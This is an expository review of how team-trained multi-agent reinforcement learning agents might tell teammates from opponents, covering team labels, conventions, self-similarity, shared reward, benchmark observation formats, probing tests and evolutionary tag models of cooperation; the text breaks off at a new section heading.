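# How team-trained agents represent who counts as a teammate

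## Team training and the possible signs of a teammate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Much of its best-known work sets teams of agents against each other. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained a five-player team for the video game Dota 2 that beat the human world champions in April 2019. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two teams of mobile robots for an arena with only enough building material for one team to finish its structure. Tactics of attack and defence developed during training.

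Team-trained agents help some agents and hinder or attack others. Their designers reward them for winning but seldom specify how they should tell teammates from opponents. An agent could rely on an explicit team label, the other agent's behavior, the other agent's resemblance to itself, or evidence that both benefit from the same outcomes. In an ordinary match, the same agents usually meet all of these criteria, so it hardly matters which one the agent uses. It matters more when the agent meets a stranger, a copy of itself working for someone else, or a human, because the criterion it learned determines whom it hinders or attacks.

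### How agents learn in teams

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated two-against-two soccer match in which each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. In the example used here, A and B play in blue against C and D in red, and A is the agent whose behaviour is in question.

Every twentieth of a second, A receives an observation, a list of 93 numbers describing its own body, the ball, the goals and the other players. It then takes an action, which here consists of a push forwards or backwards, a turn and a jump. A's policy is the rule that determines the probabilities of its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. In practice the policy is a neural network; the one for Dota 2 had about 159 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

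Reward is a number that the game returns during play, and learning adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. Designers create teams by changing how they compute this number. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) split a population into non-overlapping groups and replace each agent's reward with the average over its group. For A and B, that average is (R_A + R_B) / 2, so if A scores a goal worth 1 to the scorer, each receives one half.

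To make the teams compete, Berner and colleagues also subtract the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so that r_blue + r_red = 0 and a goal for blue lowers red's reward by as much as it raises blue's. In the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the hiders get +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the reverse. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, classes two-team games as a mixed setting because each agent has to both cooperate and compete. A is rewarded for obstructing C, though nobody programs it to do so, because A and B gain whatever C and D lose.

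Real training often mixes team rewards with individual ones. The Dota 2 system had a setting called "team spirit" that controlled how much weight each player gave to the team's average reward relative to its own. The soccer players began with a private bonus for running towards the ball, which mattered less as training went on. Passes of more than ten metres between teammates were rare at first but became as common as interceptions over the same distance.

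The remaining choice is which teammates and opponents an agent trains with. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) compares teams that learn against a fixed opponent, against themselves (self-play), or within a population of teams that are all learning. In the Dota 2 project, replicas of a single network controlled all five heroes on a side, and the opponents were the latest version of that network in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. In a population, by contrast, the players are separate learners. Liu and colleagues kept 32 players and drew four at random for each match, so a player's teammate in one match could be its opponent in another. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also used a population, in *Capture the Flag*, with one signal per match for a win or a loss.

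### Four signs an agent could go by

A team label is an explicit sign of membership in what the agent observes, such as a colour, a number or a name. A place in the input can also serve as a label. If A always receives its partner's position in one part of the input list and its opponents' positions in another, the place alone marks the partner.

When testing how agents use team labels, it matters whether they have learned the division into teams or the name of a particular team. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026), a study of how an observer can work out hidden teams from recorded play, separates the division into teams from the arbitrary index given to each team. Swapping the names "red" and "blue" throughout leaves the division unchanged. After such a swap, an agent that has learned "help whoever has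 my colour" will play as before, but one that has learned "help blue" will play against its own partner.

A behavioural convention is a way of acting that agents trained together share but other agents may not. Suppose A and B habitually follow a run down the left wing with a cross into the centre. The rules of soccer don't require this, and a partner from another training run may stand still as the ball goes past. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives the example of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where a move can convey private information and partners may interpret the same move differently. A handshake is a convention in which agents of one kind use a short sequence of actions to recognise each other before they cooperate.

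Similarity to self is how closely another agent's policy, outputs or described character match the agent's own. A cannot inspect C's parameters. It could at most compare what C does with what it would have done in C's position or, if A is a language model, rely on a description of C. Similarity is easy to confuse with convention, and the two overlap, since an exact copy of A has all of A's habits. But a goalkeeper and a striker that learned together with separate networks can share every signal and still act quite differently.

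Shared interest means that another agent gains when this agent gains, whatever the other agent's label or behaviour. It comes in degrees. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, represents it as a table T, where T_ij is the weight of agent j's reward in what agent i receives. If T has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, everyone is selfish. Equal weights within a group make what Baker calls a hard team, and unequal weights make a soft one. T is not visible on the pitch as a colour is, so an agent that relies on shared interest has to infer it from evidence, such as a pass that C had no selfish reason to make.

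All four differ from recognising an individual. A might learn that a particular player is slow to turn, which would be true whichever side that player was on. Radke and colleagues separate the two in one experiment, where an agent sees the team number of the agent it meets but not which member it is. The soccer players do not receive each other's identities either, although the part of the network that estimates future reward has a memory and can adjust to how the others have been playing. When A and B are always partners, "is B" and "is my teammate" pick out the same player in every match. Drawing the players at random makes it possible to tell the two apart.

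Agents on different teams can also have the same role. In another of Radke and colleagues' games, six agents can earn reward by picking apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. When the agents were split into two or three teams, they typically settled into four pickers and two cleaners without being assigned these roles. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that roles also emerge in language-model agents when every agent trains on one collective reward. Both teams can have a defender, so a network that identifies defenders does not necessarily identify teammates. Role and team are easy to confuse in hide-and-seek because they coincide. A unit that responds to seekers is responding to opponents when the agent is hiding and to teammates when it is seeking. To represent "teammate", the unit would have to respond to hiders when the agent is hiding and to seekers when it is seeking.

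### What it means to represent a teammate

Researchers use the word "represent" for at least three findings. The first is that the agent's input contains information about who is on whose side. The second is that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can recover that information. The third is that the information changes whom the agent helps and whom it harms.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a stricter definition that helps to distinguish these. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Carrying information is a weak condition, because it only requires that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. For example, a map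 of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink. Team colour could likewise be present in every observation but have no effect on how an agent plays.

A probe can read a value from a network even when that value has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the last number alone. Only the sum of all three feeds the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the 5 perfectly, but erasing it does not change the output.

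The same gap shows up in large models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in a nine-billion-parameter language model and split the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They then removed small sets of features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where changing some parts of the network alters the answer even though a probe recovers little about the count from them. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with its target, as the review *Understanding AI from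 the Inside* (2026) warns. This danger is acute with teammates, because a probe for "teammate" that actually detects "blue" will score just as well as long as blue players are the teammates.

Only the behavioural finding, obtained by changing the sign and watching what the agent does, shows whom the agent would attack. Two agents could receive the same labels and yield equally accurate probes, yet one might pass to a partner in the wrong colour while the other tackled that partner. The weaker findings are still useful, because an agent's policy cannot depend on a sign that leaves no trace in its observations, and a probe can show where in the network to intervene.

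Radke and colleagues' experiment is a nearly ideal case for studying team labels. An agent observes only its counterpart's team number, so any difference in treatment has to come from that number. Thirty agents in five teams meet in pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises the other agent's by b, with b larger than c. Between teammates who pool their rewards, cooperation raises the team's total by b − c. With an outsider, it lowers the team's total by c in that round. At c = 1 and b = 2, the agents learned to cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else. At b = 5, they also cooperated with outsiders, although defecting still earned more in the single round. So a policy can have a reliable label available and still treat both groups alike. These teams were not in direct competition, however, and the result may not carry over to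 games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Measurement is harder in richer games. Liu and colleagues replaced part of a player's observation with ten plausible alternatives and computed how much the probabilities of its actions shifted. The ball's position had a strong effect, and late in training the teammate's position had more effect than either opponent's alone. They also staged a scene in which a player has the ball, two opponents stand in front, and a teammate waits to one side. Early in training, the player completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with it on the other. Much later, it completed 76 and 56. These passes are a form of help that depends on where the teammate stands, but the experiment did not vary what made that player count as a teammate.

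### Four tests and what each sign predicts

In the earlier example, A and B play in blue and trained together, while C and D play in red and come from another training run. Four changes to the match would separate the signs of a teammate. B and C can swap labels but otherwise stay the same. B can start to play strangely while still trying to win. A copy of A can take C's place on the red side. Or the experimenters can leave C in red but change its reward so that C gains whenever A gains. The table shows how A would respond if it relied on only one sign.

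| A goes by | B and C exchange labels | B plays strangely | A copy of A plays for red | C now gains when A gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team label | Helps C, hinders B | Still helps B | Hinders the copy | Still hinders C |
| Behavioural convention | Still helps B | Stops helping B | Helps the copy | Still hinders C, unless C takes up A's habits |
| Similarity to self | Still helps B | Stops helping B if B now acts less like A | Helps the copy | Still hinders C, unless C comes to act like A |
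| Shared interest | Still helps B, if A has evidence besides the label | Still helps B, unless the play looks like sabotage | Hinders the copy | Helps C once A has evidence of the change |

Exchanging labels is the clearest test of whether A relies on the label to identify its teammate, and the easiest to run because it needs no new agents. In Liu and colleagues' soccer, this would mean putting B's position in the place for an opponent's position and C's position in the place for the partner's.

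The results of changing C's reward are hard to interpret. If C behaves as before and A doesn't learn of the change, A has nothing to respond to, so its continued hostility would prove little. C needs time to act on its new interest, or A needs some other way to find out. But if C then begins to behave like a member of the blue side, A may be responding to convention or similarity instead of the reward.

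Convention and similarity are nearly the same in all four columns. Telling them apart requires a player that has one without the other, such as a partner that trained beside A but has a different network and job, or an outsider scripted to perform A's handshake.

When an agent fails A's test for a teammate, A may treat it as an opponent or behave unpredictably. Every other player A met in its two-team training game was either a partner or an opponent, so A has had no practice in leaving anyone alone. We can't tell from the table what A would do, though this is what matters most for a human who joins the game. A real policy might also weigh several signs instead of relying on one, in which case A might pass to a relabelled B half as often as before.

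### Why ordinary training leaves the signs tangled

In team training, agents with the same colour also share interests, because designers use one list of teams to assign both colours and rewards. Agent A could learn a policy of helping whoever wears its colour or a policy of helping whoever gains when A gains. The two policies choose the same actions and earn the same reward in every training match. Since training depends only on reward, it doesn't favour either policy, and which one A learns depends on incidental matters such as which is easier to learn. Using a colour in the input is presumably easier to learn than inferring another agent's motives.

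Research on unfamiliar partners has mostly kept the assumption that teammates share a reward. Ad hoc teamwork studies agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of this work assumes one reward function common to the agent and all its teammates, so the agent has to adapt to unfamiliar behavior but not to different goals. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) likewise treats cooperation in mixed teams, whose members did not train together, as a joint-reward problem.

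Whether convention and similarity also correlate with team membership during training depends on which models fill the other seats. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained language models on team games of deduction and persuasion in three ways. In one, the learning model held a single seat beside frozen copies of its earlier self, against a different company's model. In another, it held every seat on its team against the same opponent. In both arrangements, whether a player talks like the learner is a near-perfect guide to which team it is on. In the third, self-play, one model held every seat on both teams. A policy of helping every copy of itself would then help the opposing team and lose, so training discourages the model from using resemblance to identify teammates.

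Self-play therefore prevents an agent from telling teammates from opponents by their similarity to itself, or by any convention that both teams share. The same is true for the Dota 2 and hide-and-seek agents, whose opponents ran on the same parameters or on earlier versions of them. Team labels still indicate which players share the agent's interests, and a copy's moment-to-moment behavior still reveals its side, since a copy in red shoots at the blue goal. Self-play also gives the agent no experience of players unlike itself, so how it would treat an unfamiliar partner remains an open question.

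Some of what He and colleagues' single-seat model learned seems to have been specific to the one opponent it trained against. On the side whose members must stay hidden, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against that opponent from 51.9% to 74.4%, but its win rate against a model it hadn't trained against stayed at 37.5%. On the side that must find the hidden players, it improved against both. The new opponent was already harder to hide from before the training, so habits specific to the training opponent are not the only possible explanation for the lack of improvement.

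To weaken the link between team labels and shared interests, Baker drew a new table of shared rewards for every game and showed it to each agent with random noise added. Agents often could not be sure who was friend or foe and had to judge by conduct. Many learned to reciprocate, defecting more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared with hard teams and no uncertainty, which are the conditions closest to ordinary team training.

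He then put three of these agents in a survival game with enough food for two and told them, truthfully, that they shared no rewards. In some versions, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. The other two had ganged up on it, even though they had no team label to go by.

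## What the training set-up tells an agent about its side

The agents in Baker's survival game had no team label. In most team games, the designers include each player's side in the observation, and many designers also limit whom an agent can hurt. The designers also choose the opponents, which determines whether an agent could have learned anything about sides from how other players act.

### How environments mark the two sides

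*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side has its own learning agent, and the game's hand-written program controls the other side. For every unit in sight, an agent receives the distance, relative x and y position, health, shield and unit type. The list marks which side a unit is on by where these values appear, not by a separate value.

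*Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the parts of an agent's observation in order: movement features, a block of values for each enemy, a block for each ally, and the agent's own features. Units are ordered by ID number, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so the second enemy block describes the same enemy throughout a battle. If that enemy is out of sight, its block contains zeros. The layout is still in use, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same four parts.

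Other environments use layers of an image for the same purpose. *MAgent* (2017) introduced a platform for grid games with hundreds of agents, including Battle, a game between two armies. In the current version, documented in Farama Foundation's *Battle*, each agent sees a 13-by-13 patch of the map in five layers. The first shows obstacles, the next two show the presence and health of the agent's own team, and the last two show the same for the other team. A soldier three squares to the left appears on the second layer if it is a friend and on the fourth if it is an enemy.

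A unit's side can also be an ordinary value in what the agent observes. *TABX*, a fast battle simulator (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), includes team affiliation among the values that describe each visible unit. OpenAI's Dota 2 and hide-and-seek agents also received lists of units or objects instead of pictures. When agents play from pixels, as the capture-the-flag agents did, the label is usually a colour. Radke and colleagues gave teammates the same colour in their apple-picking game, where each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of coloured squares.

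These formats differ in whether the label is relative or absolute. Battle's layers are relative, since "own team" means red for a red soldier and blue for a blue one. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a new five-against-five combat benchmark, also labels agents only as self, ally or enemy. An agent with such inputs cannot learn "help blue", because they never identify which team is blue. Colours and team numbers are absolute, so an agent that observes them could learn that rule.

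None of the relative formats has a place for a bystander. A bystander in a SMAC battle would have to appear in an enemy block, in an ally block or not at all. Whoever connects a trained agent to a new setting therefore has to decide which side strangers are on, and an agent that relies on those labels will treat the strangers accordingly.

Agents may not use a label even when it is clear. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *StarCraft+* that two standard learning algorithms did about as well on SMAC when their agents observed only their own ID and the time step as when they observed everything. Agents with the restricted view could not see allies or enemies, but they could still win because the battles vary so little that a nearly fixed sequence of actions is enough. A high win rate in the original SMAC is therefore poor evidence that an agent distinguishes allies from enemies. *SMACv2*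 (2022), a revision of the benchmark, addresses this by generating new team compositions and starting positions for every battle.

### Whom an agent is able to hurt

The list of actions also helped the blind agents. In SMAC, an attack takes an enemy's ID, and there is no action for attacking an ally. Medivacs, which are flying medics, have healing actions instead of attacks. Li and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark so that both sides learn, but their agents can still attack only hostile units. In MARL-BattleGrounds, too, every damaging ability targets an enemy, while the healer's abilities target an ally or the healer itself.

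In TABX, an agent strikes at an area in front of it rather than choosing a target, and the simulator damages only the enemies standing there. Similarly, a soldier in Battle attacks a nearby square, and the game ignores the attack if a teammate is standing on it. Each attack reduces reward by 0.1 and attacking an opponent adds 0.2, so attacking a teammate at best wastes a turn.

By default, Battle also rewards each soldier only for its own performance. A soldier therefore has no direct reason to help the others in its army, and they are its teammates mainly because it cannot hurt them. By the definition used here, these soldiers are not fully team-trained unless a researcher adds a shared reward.

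Farama Foundation's *Combined Arms*, a sister game, is an exception. Each army has melee and ranged soldiers, and they can attack their own side, though they earn no reward for it. An agent sees two layers for its "own team" and six for "other teams", in an unspecified order. The game has four groups (red melee, red ranged, blue melee and blue ranged) with two layers each, so the six layers seem to include the agent's allies of the other type. If so, a red melee soldier has to learn from experience which of the three "other teams" is on its side, and it can injure those allies while it learns.

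Friendly fire is also possible in simulations closer to real weapons, where designers discourage it through the reward. *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026) uses a reward that encourages robots to aim at enemies and avoid accidentally hitting allies. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts "friendly kills" among simulated aircraft and tests a penalty for damaging one's own side. The penalty reduced friendly fire, but the aircraft became more cautious and more fights ended in draws. The paper concludes that accepting some risk to teammates can improve combat performance. So a policy that hits a teammate may have accepted that risk rather than mistaken the teammate for an enemy.

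The two OpenAI games differ from all of these. Hide-and-seek has no weapons. In Dota 2, attacking one's own side can be good teamwork, because players can finish off their own badly wounded computer-controlled soldiers to deprive the opponents of part of the reward for killing them.

Where the rules prevent friendly fire, an agent has no need to learn to avoid hitting teammates. An agent trained in TABX could learn to strike whenever an enemy is in range, even if a teammate is in the way. In an environment with friendly fire, that habit would injure teammates even when the agent had correctly identified them.

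### Swapping a label that is a place

In SMAC, the block of the observation that holds a unit's values marks the unit as an ally or an enemy. Swapping the labels of B and C therefore means moving B's values from the ally block to an enemy block and C's values the other way. The list of actions also needs careful handling.

Suppose that in a SMAC-like battle, A's teammate B is two steps to its left with 45 health, and an enemy, C, is five steps to its right with 30. After the swap, A observes an enemy two steps to the left with 45 health and an ally five steps to the right with 30. If A then chooses "attack enemy 1", the shot goes to C, because the action refers to a unit's ID, which the swap has not changed. An experimenter who counted only the damage would conclude that A still recognised its partner, although A had chosen to attack the unit it observed in B's position. The experimenter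 can avoid this error by redirecting the actions along with the observations or by recording A's choices instead of their results.

Battle avoids the problem because its soldiers attack specific squares. It is enough to move B's mark from the "own team" layers to the "other team" layers in A's observation. If A then attacks B's square, its target is clear. Battle will still ignore the attack, although Combined Arms would let it hit B, so in Battle the test should count attempted attacks.

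A swap can also create a situation that A never met in training. *SCoUT* (2026), a study of communication in large teams, describes how each army in Battle starts as a dense square on its own side of the map. The soldiers next to A early in a match are therefore always its teammates, and relabelling B in the middle of A's formation puts an "enemy" where A has never seen one at that stage. If A does nothing, it may be relying on position as well as on the label, or its network may respond poorly to an unfamiliar input. Random starting positions, as in SMACv2, would make the result easier to interpret.

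Swapping the names of whole teams works as a test only when the labels are absolute. Battle's labels are not, so an agent there would receive exactly the same observations after the swap. In a game played from pixels, the whole image would change.

### One network for several agents

Teammates often share a single network, which is called parameter sharing. This speeds up learning because every agent's experience improves the same parameters. But the network gives the same action probabilities whenever it gets the same input, so agents with identical input cannot take different roles.

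The usual remedy is agent indication, which adds a marker to each observation to show which agent the network is controlling. Samvelyan and colleagues do this in SMAC with a row of numbers, one for each agent, in which the current agent's number is 1 and the rest are 0. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved that one network with agent indication can in principle contain every agent's best policy, however different those policies are. If agents 1 and 2 both receive the observation ω, the markers give the network different inputs, (ω, 1) and (ω, 2). A single policy can then be defined case by case, as π((ω, i), a) = π_i(ω, a), where π_i is the best policy for agent i and a is an action.

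For agents that see images, the marker has to be part of the picture. Terry and colleagues tested four ways of adding this marker across five games, including an extra layer that is all black or all white depending on the type of agent, and an inverted copy of the image. Two similar methods worked consistently.

An agent's own number identifies the observer rather than the player being observed, so it is not a team label, but it does change what the network can learn about sides. Terry and colleagues note that parameter sharing with agent indication is the same as simple self-play when the game is competitive. If the marker differs between red and blue agents, one network could learn a different style for each team, which would introduce an absolute distinction that the rest of the observation leaves out. Li and colleagues' red and blue teams receive identical, mirrored views, so without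 such a marker a shared network would have to play both sides the same way.

It also complicates the idea of similarity to self, because two agents with the same parameters but different markers may act quite differently in the same position. One may hold back to heal while the other charges. If A judged resemblance by comparing another player's actions with what it would have done, it could fail to recognise an agent that runs on the same network.

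### How much each sign reveals

Two research groups can use the same game and still give their agents different evidence about sides. The original MAgent armies learned Battle by simple self-play. In SCoUT, the learning agents control red and a fixed network trained beforehand controls blue, so resemblance to the learner indicates an agent's side only in SCoUT.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Consider A in a two-against-two match and take one of the three other players at random. The chance that it is A's teammate is 1/3. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact with probability p is measured in bits, by the formula H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives 1 bit for a fair coin. Here log₂(1/3) is −1.585 and log₂(2/3) is −0.585, so

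H(1/3) = (1/3 × 1.585) + (2/3 × 0.585) = 0.528 + 0.390 = 0.918 bits.

The information in a sign is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty. A correct team label removes all 0.918 bits of it, whoever the opponents are.

Now suppose that A has no label and can observe only whether a player acts as A would. Assume that A always judges this correctly and that its teammate is always a copy of A. In pure self-play, all three other players act as A would. Each still has a 1/3 chance of being the teammate, so resemblance leaves the uncertainty about each at 0.918 bits. Against scripted opponents, only the teammate acts as A would, so resemblance removes all 0.918 bits.

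If half the matches are of each kind, the steps are these:

1. The teammate always acts like A, which accounts for 1/3 of the players A meets. Opponents make up the other 2/3, and half of them, or 1/3 of all players, also act like A.
2. So 2/3 of players act like A. Half of those are teammates, which leaves an uncertainty of H(1/2) = 1 bit.
3. The remaining 1/3 act unlike A. All of them are opponents, so no uncertainty is left.
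4. The average uncertainty after the observation is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.667 bits.
5. Resemblance has therefore revealed 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits, after rounding.

Replacing half of the scripted matches with self-play removes nearly three quarters of the information that a player's behaviour gives about its team, because a player who acts like A is now as likely to be an opponent as a teammate. The same calculation works for other mixtures and larger teams. In five-against-five, four of the nine other players are teammates, so the entropy of team membership is H(4/9) = 0.991 bits.

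| Matches against opponents unlike A | Bits from resemblance, two against two | Bits from resemblance, five against five |
|---|---|---|
| None (pure self-play) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.085 | 0.102 |
| 50% | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| All | 0.918 | 0.991 |

The 20% row matches the training programme used by Hawili and colleagues. Their agents played 60% of games against the current version of themselves, 20% against recent saved copies, 15% against other fixed networks and 5% against scripted opponents. If saved copies count as similar, opponents were dissimilar in 20% of games, and resemblance gave an agent about a tenth of the information it needed to tell whether another player was a teammate or an opponent. If the agents could tell saved copies from current ones, opponents were dissimilar in 40% of games, and resemblance gave 0.225 bits.

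These numbers assume that the agent judges each player separately. An agent that compares all the players in a match can learn more, because if one player acts unlike A, the opponents are not copies, and anyone who acts like A must be the teammate. In the half-and-half case of two against two, this raises the information to half of 0.918, or 0.459 bits.

The calculation shows what evidence is available in training, but an agent may use less of it, as the SMAC agents that couldn't see anyone did. It also shows that resemblance adds nothing once A has a reliable label, because the label already removes all the uncertainty. The mix of opponents matters most for agents whose labels are missing or unreliable.

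### Shared reward without hostility

An agent may read its teammates' label perfectly without being hostile to anyone else. The best evidence is that agents cooperated with outsiders in Radke and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each agent trained its own small network over a million episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. Before each meeting, the game drew the other agent's team at random with equal probability, so with five teams an agent met a teammate a fifth of the time. It never observed whether the other agent had cooperated. Afterwards it received only its team's average reward, so it could not single out an individual for retaliation.

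The cost c was always 1, and the benefit b was 2, 5 or 10. The researchers divided the thirty agents into equal teams in six ways, from two teams of fifteen to fifteen teams of two. For comparison, they also ran all thirty as a single team and all thirty as individuals.

They also worked out when cooperation should pay for an agent that has to choose before it knows whom it will meet. Let ν be the chance of meeting a teammate. Two teammates who split their rewards each gain (b − c)/2 when one of them cooperates, while cooperating with an outsider costs c. Cooperation pays on average if

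ν(b − c)/2 − (1 − ν)c ≥ 0, which simplifies to ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

When c is 1, cooperation does at least as well as defection only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2/3 for b = 2, 1/3 for b = 5, and 2/11 (about 0.18) for b = 10. In 13 of the 18 combinations of team structure and benefit, the chance was below this threshold, so defection earned more reward.

When b was 2, the population's reward roughly followed these incentives. When b was 5 or 10, the population earned about as much under every division into teams as it did as a single team of thirty, although the incentives favored defection in 7 of those 12 combinations. At these values of b, agents cooperated with outsiders in the other divisions as well as in the five-team version.

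The formula understates the temptation to defect, because it assumes that the agent doesn't know who it is facing. The agents in the experiment did know, and their behaviour at b = 2 shows that they could cooperate only with teammates.

Radke and colleagues compare the result to the way human cooperation extends from relatives to other groups. Another possible explanation is that agents fail to detect the small loss from cooperating with outsiders. In a team of six, cooperating with an outsider lowers the team's average by only c/6, or 0.17. Cooperating with a teammate raises the average by the same amount at b = 2, but by 0.67 at b = 5. As b grows, the other members' interactions also move the average more, which may obscure the loss. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that large teams do make it harder for agents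 to learn which of their actions earned a reward. But agents in teams of two also cooperated with outsiders, and there the loss is 0.5, which is much easier to detect, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

Defecting in this game mostly means withholding help, which is much less hostile than attacking. The apple-picking game is a better test of hostility, because each agent can see everyone's colour and can punish others with a beam. The agents rarely used the beam, even though, with three teams of two, one team typically picked apples while the other two each gave up a member to clean the river. The populations with two or three teams also earned more than a population in which all six agents shared one reward.

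Radke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (2023), varied how much weight agents gave to their own reward, their team's and everyone's. Teams still cooperated with each other when agents were somewhat selfish, and agents with the best weightings earned up to 33% more than under full sharing. The agents always saw correct team labels but did not see how rewards were shared.

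These experiments suggest that sharing reward within a team is not enough to make agents hostile to outsiders, though none of them put the teams in direct competition. Agents can also become hostile without any teams. In MAgent's Gathering game, each agent can eat food directly or kill others to keep the food for itself. The trained agents rush for the food first, and when two come close, they try to kill each other.

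## Models and simulated evolution of recognition

An agent in Gathering has no reason to spare one rival over another, since any of them would eat its food. An agent benefits from being selective only when helping some agents brings it more than helping all of them or none. Biologists and game theorists studied that condition long before anyone trained neural networks in teams, mostly with small programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. These programs identify which others to help by a marker, a signal or a resemblance, and cheats exploit each in a different way.

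Most of these models use descent in place of teams and pooled reward. Successful agents leave more offspring, which inherit their rules. A rule that makes its carriers help each other can therefore spread even though helping puts the individual at a disadvantage. This gives the carriers something close to a shared interest without a designer specifying one.

### Tags and tolerance

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) uses the simplest marker, a number. Each of 100 simulated agents has a tag t between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T. When agent A meets agent B, A donates if |t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A. A donation lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. If A has tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.03, and B has tag 0.42 and tolerance 0.01, their tags differ by 0.02, so A donates to B but B does not donate to A.

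In each generation, every agent gets three chances to donate, each to a random partner. It then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring. A tenth of the offspring receive a new random tag, and a tenth a slightly altered tolerance. Agents remember nothing and rarely meet twice, so they cannot be returning favours. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, they still donated in 73.6% of meetings.

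A typical run starts with a donation rate of about 67%, because the random initial tolerances are wide. Less tolerant agents receive as much as the others and give less, so they spread. By generation 70, the average tolerance has fallen to 0.020 and the donation rate to 43%. By then, the members of a few small groups happen to have nearly the same tag as each other, and they prosper by helping each other. One of these groups grows until it makes up 75–80% of the population.

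A mutant like B can invade that group because its tag lies within the members' tolerance, but its own tolerance excludes them. The mutant collects donations from nearly everyone and gives almost nothing. Its offspring multiply and the donation rate drops. But the offspring also inherit the mutant's tag, so they donate to each other, and the rate recovers as they replace the old group. The cycle repeats. It depends on enough meetings and a low donation cost. With two chances to donate per generation instead of three, the donation rate was only 4.3%, and with a cost of 0.6 it was 2.2%.

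Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the rules made cooperation compulsory. Tolerance could not fall below zero, and even an agent with zero tolerance had to help agents with tags identical to its own. Up to 97% of a dominant group had identical tags. When they let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse to help anyone, the donation rate fell to 1.48%.

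In a reply printed with the objection, Riolo and colleagues reproduced this collapse but attributed it to how strongly mutation favoured agents that never donate. When they weakened this bias, cooperation returned, though how much depended on how much donors gave up, how often agents met and other settings. They accepted that cheats can invade any one tag group, but argued that a group of more reliable cooperators can then replace it.

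A replication by Edmonds and Hales (2003), *Replication, Replication and Replication*, found a further weakness. When they changed "less than or equal to" in the donation rule to "less than", donations stopped at every setting they tried. They then restored the original rule but fixed everyone's tolerance at zero, so only agents with identical tags could help each other. With three meetings per generation and an unbiased way of breaking ties between equal scores, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than with tolerance. Under the tie-breaking rule that best matched the published figures, the rate was zero, so even this result depends on how the program breaks ties. When they also added a very small random error each time an offspring inherited a tag, the unbiased version's rate fell from 73.7% to 4.0%.

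So the agents were recognising clones and hardly using degrees of similarity. A tag identified clones reliably only as long as it passed unchanged from parent to offspring. Once an agent can carry the right tag without the rule of helping others who carry it, the tag stops predicting who will help. Biologists use the term "green beard" for a visible trait that comes with a tendency to help others who have it. The weakness of such a trait is that a mutant can have it without the tendency to help.

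### Tags on a map

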